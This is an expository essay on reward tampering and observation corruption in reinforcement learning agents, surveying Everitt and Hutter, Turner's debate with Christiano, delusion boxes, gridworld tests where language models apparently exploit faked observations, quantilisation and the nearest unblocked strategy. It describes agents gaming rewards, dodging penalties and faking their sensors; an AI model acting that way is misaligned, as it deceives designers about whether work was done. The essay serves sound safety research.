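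A designer may also make this choice without noticing. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will act optimally afterwards, which may make it naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of a related algorithm, SARSA, may be naturally TI-considering, because SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

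The 2021 revision of the later paper makes these claims precise under three assumptions:

1. The reward function is *private*. It cannot affect the state of the world directly, only through what the agent does.
2. The reward function is *uninformative*. It carries no information about how the world will develop.
3. The reward function is *state-based*. The reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force then.

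If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent could have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the first and third assumptions hold.

Everitt and Hutter remark that the assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and that they point to real ways the design could fail. If other agents can read the reward function, it isn't private, and the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user responds to changes in the function, a TI-considering agent may change it to learn something useful from the response.

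The third assumption fails if a designer punishes corruption by lowering the reward whenever someone has altered the reward function, because the reward then depends on which function is in force. In its discussion of self-corruption, the 2018 report similarly assumes that the reward function neither rewards nor punishes corruptions of itself.

In the world with changeable parameters, a large enough penalty for changes to the reward function would give even a TI-ignoring agent a reason to walk around the user, because the user's correction also changes that function. Such a penalty therefore adds little for a current-function agent, and it can remove the agent's useful indifference to being corrected.

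### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

So far the agent has been a program that maximises a sum. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that training does not usually produce such a program. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He did not expect reinforcement learning to turn neural networks into agents whose main aim is reward.

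His argument starts from what reward does during training with policy-gradient methods. The algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network, making it more likely to repeat certain kinds of action in similar situations. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward or to want it.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processes in the robot's network led it to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. Since it has come to care about rubbish, it leaves the button alone.

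A TI-considering current-function agent reasons similarly, since it also judges a change to itself by its current aims. However, the robot's aims are whatever training has left in its network. They need not match the reward function the designer wrote, and may not include her penalty.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce animals that aim to spread their genes.

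Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner considers them irrelevant here because they require the agent to explore far more than it could in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, would maximise reward and end up wireheading. He is therefore disputing how much Theorem 19 tells us about trained networks, not the theorem itself. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. He also allows that reward might become a secondary aim, and that an agent that stumbled on the button early in training could learn to press it. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand its effects.

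Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. In his view, incomplete exploration would leave the agent with the task as its aim only if reward and task completion coincided perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Any corruption that the penalty misses violates this condition if the agent comes across it in training.

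Lukas Finnveden added that even small differences might be enough, because a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will prefer. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent whose early rewards all came from completing tasks might learn to pursue task completion, reward or both, and other features of training could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

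Large language models make the question harder. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so unlike Turner's robot, it may start with thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

Later work has mostly clarified why behaviour alone cannot show what motivates an AI. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the principle that training favours motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. An AI that seeks reward can do well under this principle, as can one with a patchwork of habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that AIs that behave almost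 identically in training may do very different things in deployment. The same post acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

There is a theoretical argument that varied training favours reward-seeking. Turner himself noted that if an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforces its own specific skills only narrowly. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. A commenter on it adds the condition that what the agent learns about seeking reward in one environment has to carry over to the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary intermediate reasoning, but also argues that several similar motives are plausible for the same reasons.

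The evidence from real systems is suggestive at best. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. This is a researcher's interpretation, not a measurement. METR found that the agents in the July 2026 incident were mainly interested in the evaluation's scorer. This fits the interpretation, but an agent might also study a scorer to find out what the task requires. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem doesn't necessarily care about reward either, because training may just have reinforced that behaviour.

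The dispute affects how the penalty could work. If the agent does maximise future reward signals, Theorem 19 applies, and a sufficiently capable agent can escape the penalty by replacing the reward function. If Turner is right, each time the agent tries corruption in training and the function detects it, the penalty makes the agent less likely to try it again. Theorem 20 requires the agent to judge its plans by the function the designer wrote, but it doesn't do so in either case. *Two notions of a goal* adds that an agent can keep acting towards a goal after training stops, when it no longer learns from feedback. From then on, the penalty can restrain it only through what it learned earlier.

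## Writing a penalty from what the reward function can observe

To penalise a corruption, a reward function has to detect it from the history alone. Everitt and Hutter list this limit among the reasons a reward function is unlikely to match its designer's preferences. They add that the function may lack a good model for inferring the state of the world from the history.

### Two worlds with the same history

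Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 when its GPS receiver reports that it has reached its destination. In one world, the car has reached it. In another, the same turns have brought the car to a different street, where a bug makes the receiver report the destination's coordinates. The car's history of actions and observations is the same in both worlds, so the reward function returns the same number.

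The designer would give a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The reward function receives the same history in both worlds, so it must return the same value, x, in both. It is then off by 1 − x in the first world and by x in the second, so it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. A penalty can't bring the larger error below 0.5, because the function has to compute the penalty from the same history.

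The best available compromise, which Everitt and Hutter define formally, is to average the designer's valuations of the state sequences that could lie behind a history, weighting each sequence by its true probability given that history. If the car really has arrived in 95% of cases with that history, the average is 0.95. Everitt and Hutter measure misalignment by how far the agent's utility function is from this average, so a design does not score worse for missing a difference that no history could reveal. But to calculate the average, the designer would need the true probabilities of the environment, which she usually doesn't have.

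### What the function gains from reading actions

The second half of Lemma 18 concerns the current-function agent, which maximises the sum U_current. If the reward function does not depend on the agent's actions, then neither does U_current, because it only adds up values of the reward function. The agent is therefore indifferent to corruption in the sense of Definition 17.

A reward function with no term for actions can still punish some corruption, even though it is called "indifferent". Everitt and Hutter comment only that such a function has limited ability to detect whether an observation is genuine. In their example, a surveillance agent gets reward for low crime and short-circuits its cameras. A designer can write a function that gives 0 for a black image. This function is still indifferent under the definition because it has no term for actions, but the agent no longer gains anything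 by blacking out the screen.

The agent could instead play a recording of a quiet street. If the images match those of a real quiet night, the designer can't penalize the recording without also penalizing the quiet night. She could have the function check for repeated footage, but the agent could then play a longer recording. A function that ignores actions can single out a fake for punishment only if the observations look wrong.

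How often an image is genuine also depends on the agent's behaviour. While the agent patrols, nearly every picture of a quiet street is genuine, but once it has learned to play recordings, hardly any are. A reward function that reads only images therefore can't assume that a fixed share of them is genuine. A function that also reads the agent's actions avoids this problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is genuine, given the whole history of images and actions, depends on how the world responds to the actions and not on how likely the agent was to choose them.

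To write a reward function that punishes corrupting actions, the designer needs a model of what each action does to the sensors in each situation where the agent might take it. An action may be a command such as "left" or a voltage on a wire, and the designer can't tell from the command alone whether it is a corruption. The same voltage might switch on a lamp in one building and burn out a camera in another.

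### A view full of fake diamonds

In their later paper, Everitt and Hutter add observation corruption to the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent now sees only four tiles, those up and to its right, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fakes stay there when the agent moves away. A second tile adds fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

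The agent starts close to a real diamond, which it can push into the goal area by stepping up and then right. It would get more observed reward by collecting four fake diamonds and carrying them to the goal area. Everitt and Hutter give the rules but no totals, so the totals below assume an episode of 50 steps, 12 moves to collect the fakes and reach the goal, and a final position from which all four visible tiles are in the goal area. The intended reward is the number of real diamonds in the goal area.

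| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond in and stop | 49 | 49 |
| Collect four fakes and stand at the goal | 152 | 0 |

The honest agent gets 1 at every step from the second onwards. The corrupting agent gets nothing for 12 steps and then 4 at each of the remaining 38. On these assumptions, corruption earns more reward in any episode of at least 16 steps. The corrupting agent would not deliver the real diamond first, because the detour would use several steps that could each earn 4, and a full view has no room for another diamond.

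A reward function without a term for actions cannot distinguish four fake diamonds in the goal area from four real ones. Adding that term lets the function compute the agent's position, because the starting square is known and each move has a predictable result. The function can then deduct reward whenever the agent stands on the special tile. This works only if the designer has a correct map. If the tile is actually one square further along, the penalty applies to a harmless square and the agent can collect fakes without being penalized. The map must also include every other tile that affects the view, even those nobody has stepped on yet.

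The designer could also refuse to count any diamond that travels with the camera, since a real diamond normally stays where it is when the agent walks past, while a fake keeps its place in the view. However, a real diamond also travels with the camera while the agent is pushing it, so the function would need another rule for pushing. An agent that could make its fakes drift across the view would also get past the check.

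Faking the view handicaps the agent, because it uses the same view to find its way. Everitt and Hutter, crediting Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, point out that this somewhat reduces the agent's incentive to tamper. The incentive grows if the reward function has its own camera, which the agent can cover without blinding itself. In the gridworld, the handicap is small anyway, because the agent has nothing left to look for once it has reached the goal.

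### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied a more general device, the delusion box, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Hibbard describes it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) as a function d: O → O that maps observations to observations. The agent chooses d, so it can leave its observations unchanged or replace them all with the one it likes best.

Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use such a box. They argued that a reinforcement learning agent would, because it gets a reward of 1 at every step inside the box and expects an average below 1 outside it. Over a long life, it makes little difference if the agent is unsure whether a box exists. For instance, suppose ordinary work brings 0.6 per step and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of finding a box. If it looks for the box and goes back to work when there is none, it can expect 0.1 × 1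 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 per step, ignoring any reward lost during the search.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a particular goal and for one that gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, since the box can produce very predictable observations. Only their knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for environments it knows nothing about, would not consistently use the box. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard cautions that these arguments, though formal, are not complete proofs. He also found the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to help much, because he wanted a method that would suit many human-designed agents.

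A current-function agent also has an incentive to use the box, as it does with any observation corruption that its reward function doesn't punish. A penalty could deter the agent only if the function could detect, from the agent's actions, that it was building or entering a box.

This approach assumes that the history contains all the agent's actions. If the agent built itself new sensors and limbs, the reward function would receive a record of only the original channels, so it could not penalize what the agent did through the new ones. The ideal agent in the 2018 model is limited to its original channels, a property that Everitt and Hutter call *action-observation grounding*.

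They acknowledge that grounding solves only part of the problem. A grounded agent can still use its original arms to build a delusion box around its original cameras. The reward function then has a complete record of the agent's movements, but the designer still needs to know what those movements achieved.

### Watering tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test that anyone could run. In one of its small worlds, an agent waters tomatoes, which later dry out again. Its reward depends on how many tomatoes appear to be watered. Stepping on a certain tile changes the agent's view so that all the tomatoes appear watered. A second function, hidden from the agent, measures performance by how many are actually watered.

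Leike and colleagues ran two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this and their other environments. After some tuning, both learned to get quite a lot of visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the visible reward. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with such a difference. They accepted that judging an agent by a function it never observes may seem unfair, but argued that real applications are likely to produce the same situation.

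The hidden performance function is easy to write here because the program that simulates the garden stores the state of every tomato. A designer outside the simulation has to write her function without that information. Leike and colleagues also note that each of their performance functions fits one environment and may not carry over to other instances of the same problem.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these worlds to four language models from 2025. None of the models had any training on them. The average results for the tomatoes were:

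| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The maxima are estimates based on the 2017 paper, where an episode could last 100 steps instead of 50, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than the distance from the maximum. GPT-5-mini had the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently gained nothing from false appearances and did the most real watering.

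Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with models exploiting the observation channel. But to avoid giving the test away, their prompts did not mention tomatoes, rewards or any goal, so a model may have stepped on the tile without looking for an advantage. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct its goal in another world, where the agent is supposed to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22. This suggests that at least part of its failure there came from not knowing the task. The tomato scores are better evidence that the two rewards can differ than that a model was trying to exploit the difference.

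### Rewarding the right history

A reward function that can't detect every corruption could instead reward only the correct behaviour. Everitt and Hutter state in Claim 7 that a history-based reward function that avoids observation corruption exists if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so a function that receives the whole history can check at each step whether the agent has followed the policy. It gives reward until the agent deviates.

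In the fake-diamond world, such a function gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stays put. The agent can still fill its view with fakes, but it gets no reward for them. The designer doesn't have to know about the special tile or foresee any other kind of corruption, because the function rewards only the one course of action she has approved.

Claim 7 is a concrete case of Leike and colleagues' argument that a suitable reward function exists, and it has a similar problem. The designer must already have the policy to write the function, and Everitt and Hutter observe that it would then usually be easier to run the policy directly than to have an agent search for a good plan.

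The two-step solution also depends on where the diamond starts. If its position varies, the function must read the first observation and work out the right moves for each case. If rocks can also block the way, the function has to solve the puzzle before it can check the agent's solution. A chess program rewarded like this would get credit only for moves that another chess program had already chosen.

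Designers want a function that recognises a finished task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to complete it. Such a function has to accept many histories, including some that the designer did not foresee, so she must again decide which of them contain a fake. She can compromise, for example by approving a few dozen routes to the goal. This makes corruption easier to exclude, but the agent can no longer find a better route than the approved ones.

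The condition in Claim 7 can also fail. In an environment that is partly random or unknown, a policy can be reliable only if the observations carry some information about the task. For example, if the car from the beginning of this section can never observe whether it has arrived, it has no policy that works in both worlds.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

The current-function agent avoids tampering with its reward function by using its current function to judge future histories. Everitt and Hutter explain why it is harder to treat the camera the same way and judge the future by what the current camera would show. A reward function takes a string of bits as its input, and the agent can run it on any string. The camera's input is the state of the world, which the agent can't simply look up and feed in.

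The agent does have its own model of the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed defining utility on this model instead of on the observations. Everitt and Hutter describe this proposal in terms of *belief states*. An agent that plans has to predict what it will observe next, and it usually keeps a summary of its history to do so. This summary, the belief state, may be a list of probabilities, such as "90% that the diamond is in the goal area, 10% that it isn't". In a neural network, it may be the network's internal state. A belief-based reward function takes the belief state as its input, and the observations serve only to keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

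Suppose the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens. Its view now shows a diamond in the goal area, but the agent knows about the tape, because otherwise it couldn't predict what it would see after taking the tape off. Its belief state still places the real diamond outside the goal area, so a function that reads the belief correctly gives no reward. The designer doesn't need a list of tricks as long as the agent understands what it has done.

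Everitt and Hutter had drawn a similar distinction in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on an inner state, and not on how it has distorted its own perception. If its utility is the reward signal, however, a delusion that fixes the signal at 1 gives it the highest possible utility. They note in a footnote that Hibbard considered his own proposal different in spirit from their formal version.

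The method works only if the belief state contains the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamond only if the diamond's position could affect a later observation. The fake-diamond world meets this condition because the view is accurate at the start and the agent can always clear it by trying to add a fifth fake, so predicting later observations may require knowing where the real diamond is. If the fakes could never be removed, an agent whose view was full of them would no longer need this information to predict its observations, and its model might not keep it.

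The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and Hutter give an example with two possible states, in which the agent is 90% confident of state 1. One model may store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would treat the second as 90% confident of state 2 and encourage the opposite behaviour. The encoding could change because the agent tampers with its model or just because the model keeps learning.

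Under Claim 8, an agent that considers changes to itself when planning may want to preserve its present model, so that its later selves pursue the same objective. This might stop it from learning a better one. Under Claim 9, an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

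Everitt and Hutter then argue that Claim 9 solves the problem of corrupted observations, but only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the task is complete. Otherwise, the agent may find and steer towards belief states that the function misclassifies. They add that if the agent has no reason to tamper with its model, the relationship between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so interpreting those beliefs is at least possible in principle. Interpretation is simple for a table of probabilities with labelled rows. For the internal state of a neural network, the designer has to find out which pattern of numbers represents a diamond in the goal area, and the agent can search for patterns that resemble it.

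A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so the two cars with the same history will have the same belief, if they run the same model, and get the same reward. Rewarding beliefs does help with deliberate fakes, because an agent has to represent a fake in order to plan it, and the reward function can use that representation. But an agent that has fooled itself by accident believes what it sees, and a belief-based function will reward it as if what it sees were real.

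The designer can reduce the reward the agent gets from such accidents by giving reward only when the belief state shows clearly that the task is done. Everitt and Hutter suggest this as a way to encourage the agent to produce histories that reveal the true state, where such histories are possible. The car would then have a reason to look for street signs instead of relying on its GPS receiver. They leave it to experiments to determine whether a function of beliefs or of whole histories is easier to design, and they think the best functions may use both.

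### When rewards are the only evidence

An agent might also work out for itself which rewards to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined this with a model they call a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It consists of the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, together with:

- a true reward function Ṙ, which gives each state s a reward between 0 and 1
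- a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in a state into the observed one: R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The agent receives the observed reward R̂(s) but should maximise the true reward Ṙ(s). In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The model makes the agent's task easier in one respect, because the agent always knows which state it is in and only the observed reward can be wrong.

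"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures success by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment from the start. An agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret across all possible environments. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11) states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case regret below half of the largest possible value.

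For example, a robot might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, where it could bake cakes. Both rewards may be genuine, or both may be corrupt, with true rewards of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same thing in either case, so it has to behave the same way. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − x per step in the first case and x in the second. Spending half its time in each room minimizes its worst-case loss, which is then 0.5, compared with 1 for the worst policy.

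The general proof uses the same trick. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that all observed rewards stay the same. An agent's true rewards in the two environments add to 1 at each step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since if any corruption is possible, observed rewards carry no information about true ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a designer writing a good penalty. A penalty for standing in the shower is right in one of the robot's two worlds and wrong in the other, so a designer who knows which world the robot is in can write the correct penalty. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that where the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, one can define a reward function without corruption, and their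 results do not apply. But a designer who doesn't know the relation can't expect the agent to discover it from its rewards alone.

### Assuming that corruption is rare

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is limited. Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. They also considered assuming that observed rewards are never far from the true ones, but this fails in all their examples, where corrupt states have a high observed reward and little or no true reward. Finally, they assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common.

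Theorem 16 shows that two natural agents can still do almost as badly as possible. One maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, given its beliefs about which states might be corrupt.

Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the rooms are corrupt. One agent settles in the room that shows 1. The true reward there could be 0.1, while the room that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, in which case the agent loses 0.9 at every step. A second agent may avoid the highest observed reward and choose the room that shows 0.9. But the observed rewards are equally consistent with that room being the bad one, in which case this agent also loses 0.9 at every step. With n risky rooms, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

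A penalty for suspiciously high rewards would have the same problem. If the function penalizes every reward above 0.95, the agent moves to the room that shows 0.9, and in the worst case that reward is the corrupt one. The second agent can avoid this if it can check one state's reward from another state, but ordinary reinforcement learning provides no way to do so.

This is a worst-case result, and an agent would rarely meet the worst case if corruption affected rooms at random. But in Everitt and colleagues' examples, the corrupt states are precisely the ones the agent prefers. An agent that searches for high rewards will tend to find the places where the reward is too high.

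Their remedy is *quantilisation*, which they take from Jessica Taylor (2016). The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. It does not need to know which states are corrupt, as long as good states outnumber them.

In an easy environment with the best choice of threshold, Theorem 23 guarantees that the average regret per step is at most

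1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. In the building with ten rooms, two of them corrupt, it is about 0.69, which is better than 0.9 but not much comfort.

Most environments do not let an agent collect high rewards by standing still. For these, Theorem 28 bounds regret by 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|), where S^δ is the set of states that supply the reward of the policies the agent chooses among. The threshold δ can be no higher than the share of time such a policy spends in its rewarding states. If the agent spends 5% of its time in those states and the rest travelling, the bound on regret is at least 0.95. The general agent would also have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

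They tested the simpler version in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Each goal tile has a true reward of 0.9, and each empty tile has a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
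| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilisers got about the same observed reward as Q-learning and far more true reward. With a single goal tile, the quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8, which the formula recommends for 25 states, did barely better than Q-learning. High rewards are rare in this grid, so the formula's assumption does not hold. Results also varied widely between runs of the same quantiliser, as expected of an agent that picks a place at random and then stays there.

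Quantilisation might work well against corruptions that take a long and unusual sequence of actions, since few of the available policies would include one. But in the model, each state is either corrupt or not, whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box. If an agent has a picture taped to its lens, every state it visits is corrupt, so corrupt states are no longer rare.

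## What one unlisted corruption costs

Because new corruptions keep appearing, suppose the designer settles for a nearly complete list. For example, a current-function agent can work honestly for a total reward of 6, or it can use one of five corruptions, which return 10, 9.5, 9, 8 and 6.5. Honest work has an intended value of 6. Each corruption leaves the task undone, so its intended value is 0. The designer adds penalties one at a time, starting with the corruption that has the highest return, and each penalty lowers the return on that corruption below 6.

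| Corruptions punished | Agent's best option | Reward | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corruption returning 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One | Corruption returning 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Two | Corruption returning 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Three | Corruption returning 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Four | Corruption returning 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Five | Honest work | 6 | 6 |

The first four penalties leave the intended value at 0. Adding them in a different order would not help, because 31 of the 32 possible lists of penalties, including the empty one, give the same result. As the four penalties are added, the reward falls from 10 to 6.5. A reward of 10 might have made the designer suspicious, but 6.5 looks like the result of honest work that went slightly better than she expected.

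The result is this extreme because the agent always takes the option with the highest reward and the corruptions get none of the task done. If the last corruption still did half the task, four penalties would raise the intended value to 3. A partial list also helps if the agent doesn't always maximise reward, such as a quantiliser that picks at random among the options that still return at least 6. Its average intended value is 1 with no penalties, 3 with four and 6 with five, so the last penalty still adds more than the other four together.

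### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, describes it as a foreseeable problem with penalty terms. Suppose an agent's decision rule ranks option X highest, and the designer adds a penalty that she thinks excludes every option of X's kind. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

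In practice, tricks that work well tend to have close variants that also work well, although the five corruptions on the menu could be unrelated. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour was probably valuable by the agent's own measure, so something very close to it is likely to be valuable too, and may be just as dangerous.

The fake-diamond world has such a family. With four fakes in view, the corrupting agent earned 152 in 50 steps, compared with 49 for honest work. If the designer penalises every view that contains four diamonds, the agent can carry three fakes and earn 114, assuming it still needs 12 moves to reach the goal. If she also penalises views with three, it can carry two and earn 76. Only a single fake, at 38, earns less than honest work.

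A reader commenting on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that people who patch real systems know them well enough to write a "semi-general patch". For example, a designer who knows that the room holds only one real diamond can penalise every view that contains more than one, which rules out most of the fakes at once. But if the real diamond is stuck in a corner, a view with a single fake diamond earns more reward than any honest behaviour, and the patch does not cover it.

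### Attributes left out of the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete reward functions. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the designer's utility increases with each of them. The robot's reward function is fixed and depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

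Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward function counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that every floor is 0 and the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. If the system moves them to 4.5, 4.5, 5.4 and 5.4, utility rises to 19.8. But the system can still increase its reward, so it continues until the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

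Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward function includes. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which omitting even one attribute eventually makes utility fall below any given level. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when further gains in an attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they require.

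A designer could try to apply the theorems to corruption by treating "the lens is clear" and "the reward code is intact" as attributes, but these attributes do not fit the model well. In the model, the robot reduces an omitted attribute because it needs the resources elsewhere, whereas taping over a lens frees no resources for moving diamonds. The reward function also receives the true value of every attribute it includes, so the robot can raise its reward only by improving one of them, which rules out observation corruption from the start. The theorems are about bad specification, and they support the lesson of the menu only by analogy.

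Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are more relevant to a preprogrammed agent. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any increase in a suitably chosen reward also increases utility. They admit that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown. If the designer can also replace the reward function at regular intervals, the robot can reach the best possible state even though each function rewards only two attributes. This result requires further assumptions about utility and the resource constraint, but it suggests that a reward function needs to be complete largely because nobody can revise it later.

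### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds however an agent searches for its policy. They compare the true reward function with a *proxy*, the function the designer writes. The two are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and a policy that scores higher than another on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward.

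Skalse and colleagues count tampering as reward hacking too. They note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state captures its effects.

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms. If she rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, and the proxy is hackable. An unlisted corruption does more harm than an unlisted kitchen, because the robot gains nothing from leaving the kitchen dirty, whereas the agent in the menu example gets 6.5 for a corruption that the list misses.

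Theorem 1 covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Among these policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it ranks every pair as the true reward does, or one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. By Corollary 2, the same holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

This sounds fatal to a penalty, but the menu shows how little it may mean in practice. Suppose the designer has covered all five corruptions, so that one of them now returns 2 and the others return 0. Compare two policies:

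- Policy A works honestly 95% of the time and otherwise uses a corruption that returns 0. Its reward is 5.70 and its intended value is 5.70.
- Policy B works honestly 94% of the time and otherwise uses the corruption that returns 2. Its reward is 5.76 and its intended value is 5.64.

The reward function ranks B above A and the designer prefers A, so the two functions are hackable. But the agent's best policy is still to work honestly all the time, and choosing B over A is only 0.06 worse by the designer's function. A penalty has to rank an honest policy first, which is a much weaker requirement than unhackability. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They chose it because a trained agent may not end up with the best policy.

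Theorem 2 is more encouraging. It states that for any finite set of policies there is an unhackable proxy that differs non-trivially from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the theorem holds only if the policies' *visit counts* do not all lie on a single line, a condition missing from the original statement. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

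The simplest exception is a set of two policies, such as honest work and one corruption. Every proxy either ranks them correctly and is equivalent to the true reward, reverses them and is hackable, or ties them and is trivial. The six options on the menu satisfy the added condition, so the corrected theorem applies to them.

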